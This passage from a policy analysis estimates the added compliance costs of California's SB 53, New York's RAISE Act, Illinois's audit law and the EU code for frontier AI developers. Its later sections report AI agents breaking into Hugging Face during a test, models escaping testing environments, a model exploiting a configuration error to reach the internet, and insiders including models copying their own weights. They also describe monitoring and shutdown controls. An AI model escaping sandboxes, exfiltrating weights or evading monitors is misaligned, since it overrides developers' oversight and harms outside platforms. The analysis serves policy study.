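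Critics object to this feature. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that a company could in effect announce that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks because it considers them unimportant, and that it could drop a commitment by publishing an updated policy. The second point follows directly from the law's text. The first is less certain, because the enacted law requires a developer to describe how it approaches each topic, and California's attorney general might argue that "nothing" isn't a description. Few companies would want to publish such a statement anyway, but they could publish a vague one that means much the same.

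The group also objects that nobody routinely checks whether companies keep their commitments. It says the state would have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions, so it might act only in egregious cases. Ziosi and colleagues are more positive in their Carnegie Endowment report of November 2026. They describe SB 53 as "trust but verify" because companies design their own safety practices and government bodies have the power to check their claims. The critics are right that the statute provides for no regular inspection or audit, though it requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports and allows the attorney general to sue. Even Ziosi and colleagues want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

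Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* reaches a similar conclusion, describing the law's requirements as "disclosure of intentions." It rates SB 53 against ten principles on a four-level scale. The law is rated "partial" on security, transparency and cooperation, "vague" on five principles including safety and accountability, and "absent" on data stewardship and explainability.

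The ratings deserve little weight. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025), an earlier scoring of the bill under the same principles, was the unedited output of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Some of the principles also concern matters that SB 53 was never meant to regulate, such as intellectual property rights in training data. But the gaps the later analysis identifies are easy to confirm in the statute, which does not require independent audits, red-teaming or the ability to shut a model down.

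The laws add little cost and provide weak verification because they require neither an audit nor a minimum standard. An audit would cost money and a minimum standard would force some companies to do more, so requiring either would raise the added cost and probably the benefit.

### What New York adds

The two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster. For a developer that already complies with California's law, these parts of New York's RAISE Act should add almost no cost. The act has no whistleblower protections, so its added cost comes mainly from faster incident reports, disclosure statements, and the new office.

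New York requires an incident report within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer may therefore have to report before it has finished investigating. A company that operates in both states will probably design its procedures around New York's deadline, which also satisfies California's. The extra cost is for engineers and lawyers who can make a decision within three days, including over a weekend.

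The disclosure statement is a form of registration. A large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without one, and must renew it every two years or when its ownership or other important details change. It lists the company's names, addresses, contacts and major owners. For a privately held company, the major owners are everyone who holds a stake of 5 percent or more, or held one in the past five years. None of this has a parallel in voluntary safety practice, but a company's lawyers already have most of the information.

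The new office in the state's Department of Financial Services could cost developers more, because they must share its operating expenses pro rata. If the office spent $4 million a year (an invented budget) and five large developers split the cost equally, each would pay $800,000, nearly three times the highest first-year paperwork cost in the earlier conversion of Rinehart's estimates. No company would voluntarily pay for its own state supervisor, so the business-as-usual share b is 0.

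The office can also write rules. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that California gave no such broad power to the agency that oversees SB 53. According to Morrison Foerster, New York's office may impose additional reporting or publication requirements, so developers can't yet know the full cost of the act. The department has almost a decade of experience regulating cybersecurity, which makes it more likely than a new agency to use its powers.

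### Duties the legislatures dropped

Earlier versions of both laws would have cost developers more. Newsom vetoed California's first attempt, SB 1047, in September 2024. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, introduced SB 53 the next year. The table lists the main duties that legislators or governors removed.

| Duty | Where it appeared | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut a model down completely | SB 1047 | The July 2025 draft of SB 53 only made developers disclose whether they had it, and the final law omits even that |
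| Safeguards in place before training starts | SB 1047 | Neither current law has it |
| Yearly outside audit | SB 1047 and SB 53's July 2025 draft | Legislators removed it from SB 53 |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | SB 1047 and the June 2025 RAISE bill | New York removed it when it amended the act |
| Public reports on risks from internal use | SB 53's July 2025 draft | Replaced by confidential summaries |
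| Reports of any unauthorized access to model weights | SB 53's July 2025 draft | Limited to cases of death or injury |
| Whistleblower protection for all employees and contractors | SB 53's July 2025 draft | Limited to employees who work on these risks |

Most of these duties went beyond what companies were doing. The audit is the clearest example, since no leading developer paid an outsider to check every year whether it followed its whole framework. The July 2025 draft would have delayed the audit requirement until 2030 to give the small auditing industry time to grow, but legislators still removed the requirement.

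A shutdown requirement would have affected companies very differently. A developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but if it publishes the model's weights, as Meta did, it can't switch off the copies that other people have downloaded. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that critics called the requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development.

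New York's ban on deploying models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" was closer to existing promises. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments had already agreed not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a limit, but each company set its own limit. Under the ban, a court could have decided what was unreasonable, so a developer that followed its own framework could still have broken the law. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity," and the amendments followed.

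Officials and critics explain these changes differently. Newsom said in his veto message that regulation should be based on an empirical analysis of AI systems and their capabilities. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of SB 53 to lobbying by the technology industry. Both may have played a part.

Legislators also made SB 53 stricter in places. The July draft counted a risk as catastrophic only above 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the final law lowered the threshold to 50. The final law also explicitly requires developers to comply with their frameworks, while the July draft required them to write, implement and publish one. It kept some duties that go beyond existing practice, including the reports to the state and the anonymous channels.

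Still, the two final laws leave out the most expensive of the proposed new duties. That is partly why they add little cost, so their added cost is a poor guide to that of a later law that brings those duties back.

### The first year under SB 53

Wiener said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge the law, which had been in force for little more than a month. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) also reports that he predicted audit requirements could return under California's next governor.

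Two policy reports that autumn generally supported the law's approach. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step, but they urge California to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They point out that models have gained unauthorized access to external databases since the law passed. Their concern is reasonable because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Their report has ties to both government and industry, since one of its writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic.

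Ziosi and colleagues add that California still has to decide which companies the law should cover. How detailed frameworks should be is also undecided, and this directly affects the cost. A company can describe its testing in two paragraphs at almost no expense, but a full account of each test would take staff time and a careful check for trade secrets.

The public can read the frameworks and system cards, but not the filings that are new under the law. Incident reports, summaries of internal-use risks and employees' reports to the state are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing yearly summaries of incidents in 2027, without naming companies, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. Until then, there is no official count of the incidents developers have reported. The summaries need not include what the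 reports cost to prepare.

California has meanwhile moved closer to requiring audits. In 2026, Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing, though neither requires developers to hire an auditor. According to Moses (2026), in the LessWrong forum post *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved verification organizations, and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029.

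On November 18, 2026, Newsom released recommendations that go much further. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they followed dozens of incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Under the recommendations, the state would set baseline safety standards, and companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would also need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Another proposal would let the state cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

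These recommendations are not law, but they would restore several of the duties that California dropped in 2024 and 2025. They would also raise the cost of complying with SB 53, which is low because the law holds each developer only to its own description of its practices. If the state required 30 tests per model, the hypothetical developer that runs 20 would pay another $1 million per model, and its competitor that runs five would pay another $2.5 million.

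## What do the Illinois audits and the EU code add?

Illinois passed the kind of audit requirement that California and New York had removed from their bills. The House voted 110 to 0 for SB 315 in May 2026 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini calls the yearly independent audit a first for a US state AI law. The EU code has no such audit, but it sets minimum levels of testing and security, which the American laws leave to each company. For several of these duties, the business-as-usual share b is probably low even at the leading developers.

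### The Illinois audit, step by step

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor each year. The duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

The developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee, which cannot depend on the audit's results. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must be demonstrably competent and have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that works with outside specialists could therefore qualify. The state doesn't license auditors or approve the developer's choice.

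The auditor checks compliance with one section of the act, which largely repeats California's duties on safety frameworks, transparency reports, risks from internal use and false statements. The duties on incident reports and whistleblowers are in other sections, so the audit doesn't have to cover them directly. But the safety framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and an auditor would check whether staff follow that description.

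Much of the evidence is private. The developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It may require auditors to read the material on its premises and restrict them from taking notes or making copies.

The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied," describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has put senior people in charge and given them enough authority.

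The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must explain what kind of information it removed and why. Under the statute, officials who ask for access also get a report with redactions, although according to one summary of the act in the National Law Review, the full reports go to the state.

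The first audits may not reveal much. Illinois will start requiring developers to have a framework on the same day it starts requiring audits, so an auditor hired in January 2028 would have no earlier compliance with the framework requirement to examine. The act also sets no deadline for finishing the first report.

The rest of the act adds little for a developer that already complies with the laws in California and New York. The developer must register every year, rather than every two years as in New York, and pay a share of the agency's costs. It must also publish its risk summaries in a machine-readable format.

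Illinois could let developers comply with a federal law instead of its own if the federal law required equivalent audits and incident reports. According to the National Law Review, the FRONTIER Act included independent audits when its sponsors introduced it in July 2026. If Congress passed such a law and Illinois recognized it, one audit could satisfy both governments, and the Illinois audit requirement would add almost no cost.

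### Testing a model and auditing a company

The outside checks that developers already buy or accept are mostly tests of the model. Suppose a framework includes a promise to test each model for hacking ability and to show a safety committee the results before release. An outside tester checks whether the model can break into a network. An auditor checks when the company ran its own test, whether the committee saw the results in time, and whether staff turned on the safeguards the committee ordered. The two checks can give different results, because a company can ignore its framework and still release a harmless model, or follow it fully and release a dangerous one.

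*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of outside review: compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its framework, and adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework is good enough to control the risks. The Illinois audit is mainly a compliance review, so a developer with a weak framework could pass it easily.

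Homewood and colleagues report that by May 2025 Anthropic and the Abu Dhabi company G42 had already committed to commissioning compliance reviews, and OpenAI to outside audits of its security controls. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) reports that one developer's framework required regular independent security audits, while others did not mention any audit function. These are written promises, and a security audit covers only one part of a framework. For the yearly audit, b is therefore probably above zero at two or three companies and zero at the rest.

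Homewood and colleagues also describe reviews ranging from "minimalist" to "comprehensive". The table compares these two with the Illinois audit. The Big Four are the accounting firms Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC.

| | Minimalist review | Comprehensive review | Illinois audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm with subject experts | An independent firm that has worked with frontier safety experts |
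| Evidence | Documents such as published policies and organization charts | Also internal records, interviews and technical systems | Whatever is reasonably necessary |
| Timing | Occasional | Every 12 months | Every year |
| What the public sees | That a review took place | A summary report | A summary and the redacted report |
| If the company fails | No delay to its work | Some work waits until key areas comply | No automatic delay |

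Illinois requires yearly audits and a published report, so a minimalist review would not satisfy it. Its publication requirement goes further than the comprehensive version. It is less clear how much evidence the auditor must examine, because developers and auditors will have to work out what is "reasonably necessary." Reading documents and interviewing ten people costs much less than inspecting the company's monitoring systems, but an auditor who did either might claim to have met the standard.

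*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. It describes the first as the peak of current practice. At the second, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's own statements, and assess the company as a whole. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers and describes the top two as not yet feasible. The Illinois audit resembles the second level in scope, since it covers the company's controls as well as its models. But the act does not set a level of assurance, so an auditor could accept many of the company's statements without checking them.

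### What an audit might cost

There seems to be no published price for an audit of this kind. Homewood and colleagues expect "substantial time and financial costs" because managers and employees spend time on negotiations and interviews, lawyers oversee which documents the reviewer sees, and the reviewer charges a fee that usually rises with the length of the job. Some of these costs are the same however narrow the review is, so they are a bigger burden for small companies. Illinois mostly avoids this problem by requiring audits only of companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

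The Future Society assumed in its 2023 estimate that an outside expert would charge $3,000 a day to test a model. The fees below are rough calculations that apply this rate to invented team sizes and durations.

| Size of audit | People | Working days | Fee | Share of $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3 | 20 | $180,000 | 0.04% |
| Medium | 6 | 40 | $720,000 | 0.14% |
| Large | 10 | 60 | $1,800,000 | 0.36% |

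The medium audit costs about two and a half times the highest first-year estimate ($283,000) for all the paperwork under the New York bill. Besides paying the fee, the developer spends its own staff time on the audit. The language-model estimate for that bill included 300 to 400 hours for arranging audits, or about $30,000 to $40,000 at the lawyers' wage used earlier. That is probably too low if auditors interview many employees, but the fee would still be the larger part of the total cost.

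Even the large audit is cheap for a company of this size. It would still be one of the biggest additions in the state laws, because b is close to zero and a company can reduce the cost, but not avoid it, by writing a more modest framework.

Audits can also create a security risk, which adds to their cost. Homewood and colleagues cite research identifying 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public firms between 2000 and 2020. In one case, someone at Amazon Web Services found a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to access stored data belonging to the bank Capital One. Developers can reduce this risk by escorting auditors on site and recording which files they open, though this takes staff time. Audits can also expose weaknesses that developers then fix, so the overall effect on security may be positive.

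### Who could do the audits?

The supply of qualified auditors is small. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes the field as "relatively nascent" and finds that few outside organizations can do rigorous and secure assessments. The Forum represents the companies that auditors would examine, so it has some interest in stressing the difficulty. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for organizations that evaluate AI systems, have different interests but agree that the number of auditors has to grow quickly. They propose an accreditation system and a body to oversee the auditors.

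Demand under the Illinois act is small too. If it covers the five to eight companies that Brookings estimated for California's law, there would be five to eight audits a year. A medium audit takes 240 person-days, so eight would take 1,920 person-days, or the full-time work of about nine people at 220 working days a year. It should be possible to find nine qualified people by 2028, but finding nine without conflicts of interest may be harder, because many of the people who understand frontier safety are current or former employees of the developers or own shares in them.

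A shortage of qualified auditors would also raise fees. If auditors could charge $6,000 a day, every fee in the table would double. The evaluation groups with the most relevant experience might have to choose between auditing a company and being paid to test its models, depending on how Illinois interprets "financial interest." Accounting firms have plenty of staff and long experience with audits, but they would need outside help to judge whether a company tested its models for biological-weapons risks in the way it promised.

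Brundage and colleagues also warn that an auditor paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient if it wants the same client next year, even if the fee for this year's audit is fixed. They suggest alternative payment models, standard contracts, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. Illinois has rules only on financial interests, fixed payment and disclosure of conflicts. Adding measures like those Brundage and colleagues suggest would make the audits more credible and probably more expensive.

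### The comparison with Sarbanes-Oxley

A useful comparison is Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. American companies were already supposed to have internal controls that kept their accounts accurate, such as a rule that two people must approve a large payment. Section 404 required managers of listed companies to report on whether these controls worked, and outside auditors to attest to the managers' assessment.

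In the formula for added cost, b for the controls themselves should have been close to 1, because companies were already supposed to have them. The new work was proving that they did. A manager who had always checked large payments now had to record each check, someone had to test the records, and an auditor had to review the tests. If a control existed only on paper, the company also had to start carrying it out, so its true b had been lower than everyone assumed.

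The same could happen at AI developers. Suppose a framework contains 50 checkable promises, and gathering evidence for each takes staff 40 hours (both figures are invented). The total is 2,000 hours, or about $200,000 at the lawyers' wage, even if the company has kept every promise. With only ten checkable promises, it would spend about $40,000. An audit therefore gives developers a reason to write shorter and vaguer frameworks.

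The cost of section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act would be a poor forecast of the cost of AI audits. Financial auditors belonged to a large, established profession and worked from detailed accounting standards, while AI auditors have few agreed methods. AI auditors will also have little chance to spread the cost of developing methods across many clients, because there are only a handful of AI developers, whereas section 404 covered thousands of listed companies. And unlike companies preparing their accounts, AI developers write the rules that auditors will check them against.

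Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading "within days or weeks" as a company changes its models or the software around them. They recommend combining periodic reviews with automated monitoring and extra checks after major releases. A yearly audit of the kind Illinois requires would be cheaper, but its findings could be out of date before the developer has to publish them.

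### Where the EU code goes further

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten safety and security commitments that developers can adopt to show compliance with the EU AI Act. The next table compares the main ones with the three state laws.

| Subject | State laws | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Single incidents with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Four named risks, plus any others the developer identifies |
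| Quality of testing | Each developer decides | At least "state-of-the-art" |
| Security of model weights | Describe the precautions and follow them | Protect against attackers with a stated level of skill and money |
| Outside tests of a model | Disclose how far outsiders took part | Required, with two exceptions |
| Report on a new model | Public, with summaries of risk assessments | Detailed and mostly confidential, to the EU's AI Office |
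| Theft of model weights | Report it if someone dies or is injured | Report it within five days |
| Check on whether the company follows its framework | Yearly outside audit in Illinois only | Yearly assessment by the company itself |

The phrase "state-of-the-art" greatly affects cost. Samwald and colleagues define best practice as the methods that developers accept as the best available, and the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology "that goes beyond best practice." A developer that tests its models as well as its competitors do may therefore fall short. The requirement also rises over time, because a better testing method becomes part of the state of the art soon after somebody invents it.

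Under California's law, the hypothetical developer that runs five safety tests per model can keep running five if it describes them accurately, but the EU code would require it to catch up with the leading developers. The difference in existing practice between xAI and Anthropic should therefore affect their costs much more in Europe than in California. The code allows less advanced methods where they can conclusively rule out a serious risk, and it lets developers skip some tests for a model that is no riskier than one they have already assessed. Most of the cost therefore comes from models more capable than earlier ones.

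### A wider list of risks

Every developer that follows the code must assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large groups of people or important decision-makers.

The first three risks are close to those covered by the state laws and many companies' frameworks. Manipulation is the main addition. A model that persuaded millions of voters with lies tailored to each of them would not meet the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk, because such persuasion need not injure anyone. For each risk, the developer must describe realistic scenarios, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and set measurable levels at which the risk becomes unacceptable.

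Developers must also look for other risks to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples include discrimination, environmental damage and the concentration of power. A developer has to consider the list and identify the risks that its model could make serious on a large scale, but doesn't need to run a full set of tests for every item. This takes staff time even when the developer concludes that no further test is necessary.

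### The required level of security

Under the EU code, a developer's defenses must withstand a team of about ten experienced hackers who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. The code assumes the team already has major hacking infrastructure but no access to the company. The developer must also defend against insiders, which include AI models that try to copy their own weights to another machine. It must add to these threats any other attackers it expects, but the code doesn't explicitly require protection against a foreign intelligence service.

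The developer must keep a register of every device and location that holds a copy of unreleased weights. It must encrypt the weights in storage and transit, check at least every six months who has access, and run background checks on employees who could read or change them. It must also have people attack the defenses to test them. The developer may replace most of these measures with others that achieve the same purpose. The security commitment does not apply to models that are less capable than one the public can already download, and it ends for each model when the developer publishes that model's weights.

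The gap between these measures and existing practice could be large, but outsiders can't measure it. In the scores for the White House commitments, no frontier developer had public evidence for all three broad indicators on weight security, and the code is much more specific. Homewood and colleagues note that Anthropic is certified to ISO 27001, a general standard for information security. The certification is evidence of an organized security program, but it doesn't show whether the program would stop the ten hackers.

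An analyst could use the public evidence to defend either b = 0.9 or b = 0.4 for weight security. The added cost would be six times as high at 0.4, since 0.6 of the gross cost would be new instead of 0.1. Security is also one of the more expensive duties, so this is probably the largest uncertainty in the cost of the European rules. The state laws avoid this uncertainty by requiring developers only to describe and follow their own security practices.

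### Outside evaluation and reports to the AI Office

The EU code requires qualified, independent outsiders to evaluate a model's serious risks in addition to the developer's own tests. These evaluators need suitable access, which can include a version of the model with most of its safeguards removed, and enough time. The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.

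A developer may skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call that stays open for 20 business days. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. Developers might use this second exception often because so few evaluators are available, and the code does not require them to pay whatever an evaluator charges.

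If a developer hired two evaluators for each of the four named risks, and each worked 20 days at $3,000 a day, it would pay $480,000 per model. The team size is again invented, but the total is in the same range as The Future Society's estimate of €410,000 for outside tests of the largest models. OpenAI and Anthropic already work with outside testers, so they already do part of this. Delay could cost more than the fees. The earlier hypothetical developer lost about $1 million in sales for each week of delay, so a four-week wait would cost it about $4 million. It could avoid most of that by letting the outside evaluators work while its own staff finish their tests.

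After release, the developer must also give some independent researchers free access to its most capable model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

The report to the AI Office is much more detailed than a typical system card. The developer must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable, supply all the relevant test results, and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It must also describe its security measures and its plans for developing the model over the next six months. Unlike the redacted audit reports in Illinois, the reports the AI Office receives are complete, except where national security law requires redactions. A developer generally has to update the reports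 on its most capable models every six months.

A developer that tests its models well already has most of this information, so b may be fairly high for the content. Organizing it for a regulator is mostly new work, as is writing a justification before each release that officials can later compare with what happened.

### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Many of the 21 are small firms, and their signing is little evidence of what the safety commitments cost, because the Safety and Security chapter applies only to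 providers of the most advanced models.

A refusal to sign the code is weak evidence that a company expected high costs, because companies that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act. Each company compares the cost of following the code with the cost of proving compliance another way. If the code would cost a developer 10 and another method 8, refusing to sign saves 2, but the developer still spends 8 to comply with the Act. Meta may have refused because it expected another method to be cheaper or to leave it more freedom. It could also have objected to the copyright chapter, which is unrelated to the cost of safety work.

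xAI's choice is more informative. It accepted the chapter with the heaviest safety duties, although it later got the lowest grade of any American developer in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index. Either it expected to close the gap at a bearable cost, or it thought that regulators would tolerate slow progress. Mistral signed the whole code even though it had not published a safety framework by December 2025. As with the Seoul commitments, a signature alone is not evidence of the practice.

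Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules by requesting information, demanding access to models or ordering recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

The added cost attributed to the American laws depends on which laws are counted first. The European duties took effect in early August 2025, almost two months before California enacted SB 53. An analyst who counts laws in the order they arrived would attribute much of the shared work on frameworks and risk assessment to the EU, at least for developers that sell their models in Europe. The state laws would then add mainly their own reports, fees and employee protections, plus the audit in Illinois.

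## Would developers keep these practices if no law required them?

In 2025 and 2026, developers loosened some safety promises and, after serious accidents, added controls that took time and money. A static baseline, which assumes that today's practices continue, could therefore make a law's added cost look too low or too high.

### Promises that companies loosened

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, came with a pledge, quoted by the games magazine PC Gamer, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's progress outstripped its "ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures." Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call that version the policy's most significant update yet.

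Anthropic (2026) said its thresholds had been hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results alone did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and more powerful models appeared before such studies ended. Anthropic also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate" and said that a company acting alone might be unable to build the safeguards required at Anthropic's higher levels. It cited a RAND report that describes the strictest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible."

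Cost also affected the decision. Anthropic says it introduced its current level of safeguards "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company" and warns that this may not hold for more capable models. If other developers think the same way, they will keep cheap practices and drop expensive ones. The business-as-usual share b would then fall first for the expensive duties, where it has the largest effect on added cost.

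The same revision also introduced risk reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months and has outside experts review in certain circumstances. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it calls its own safety goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared." The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic has replaced hard commitments with its own judgment of whether the benefits exceed the risks, though he thinks it more honest to drop a promise openly than to break it silently.

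OpenAI wrote an exception into its policy. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company addresses what it will do if a rival "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements." Its reasoning seems to be that strict safeguards at one company do less good once a similar system is available without them. OpenAI promises that before making such a change it would

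- confirm that the risks have actually changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- check that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

According to Fortune (2025), critics of the update singled out this clause. It resembles Bores's example of a company that cuts its testing because a competitor has. The conditions limit how far OpenAI could go, and the promised public acknowledgment should let outsiders see when it uses the clause. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions. Its future practice therefore depends partly on what its least careful competitor does, so any fixed value of b for OpenAI is doubtful.

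In the same update, OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework. It said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Fortune describes this as a change from mandatory testing to voluntary consideration. The EU code, published three months later, made developers assess harmful manipulation. In May 2026, OpenAI listed harmful manipulation among the risks in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document it wrote to meet legal requirements. OpenAI calls its approach there "exploratory" and says monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. An analyst who treated persuasion testing as settled practice in early 2025 would have understated what the EU code added.

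*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, so the report is weak evidence that its safety practices have declined.

None of the three state laws requires a developer to pause training, so Anthropic's decision hardly changes b for the duties those laws impose. It matters more as evidence of what companies do when a promise becomes burdensome. Anthropic made the change less than two months after California's SB 53 took effect. The company addresses its legal duties in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and California lets a developer revise even that if it publishes its reasons. A company can therefore weaken its practices even while the law is in force.

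Average practice could also decline without any company changing its policy. Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Some will come from companies that already have safety programs, but if others come from less experienced newcomers, the average b across all covered developers will fall.

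### Controls that companies added

During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then introduced controls that went well beyond its earlier practice. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework* reports that OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring with a new system designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious behavior, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

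This monitoring is expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead at about 20 percent of computing. For a hypothetical developer that spends $100 million a year on the computing it monitors, the overhead would be $20 million, about 70 times the highest first-year estimate for paperwork under the New York bill.

After a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access on September 20, OpenAI again stopped work, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's Chinese news article *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The article also describes a new control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Training resumed on October 1 without internet access, after OpenAI had used teams of AI agents to look for ways out, according to The Straits Times'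 *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in 2026. One could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the groups it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings in October.

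OpenAI has also applied its voluntary policy when doing so was inconvenient. *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, designated Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, which required stronger safeguards. OpenAI later held back the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) acknowledges that the company's new requirements "slow the pace of model releases." Accepting delays in a competitive market is better evidence of a developer's intentions than signing a pledge.

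Still, OpenAI did most of this after a serious accident. As in the Mercatus Center's example of an industrial plant, the new controls belong in the baseline if OpenAI would have added them without a new law. OpenAI says its August measures were part of a wider tightening as its models became more capable, not solely a response to the Hugging Face breach. That would make the controls more likely to last. If they were mainly a reaction to the breach, OpenAI might relax them after a few years without another one.

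OpenAI also faced a class action over the breach under a California computer fraud law, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. General laws like this one would remain in force if the state AI laws disappeared, so an analyst should include the precautions they encourage in the baseline and exclude those a company takes because of SB 53. The two are hard to separate when SB 53 and a general law both apply to the same accident.

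The new controls reduce the added cost of the current state laws by less than their expense suggests, because those laws require almost none of them. They could reduce the added cost of later laws by more. If California adopted the shutdown procedures that Newsom recommended in November, OpenAI's 35-second control would probably cover part of the work, which would raise b for OpenAI but not for a developer without such a system.

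OpenAI is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which makes its future practice harder to predict. It announced the rewrite in August, but its *Safety* news page lists no new version among its posts from October 7 to November 9. A new version could commit OpenAI to keeping the autumn's controls, or give it more freedom to relax them.

Other developers have made similar promises. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to letting them in. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Such regular access would go further than METR's occasional tests and reviews. It would also make a yearly audit cheaper if the auditor could rely on the evaluators' earlier work.

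### The White House accord

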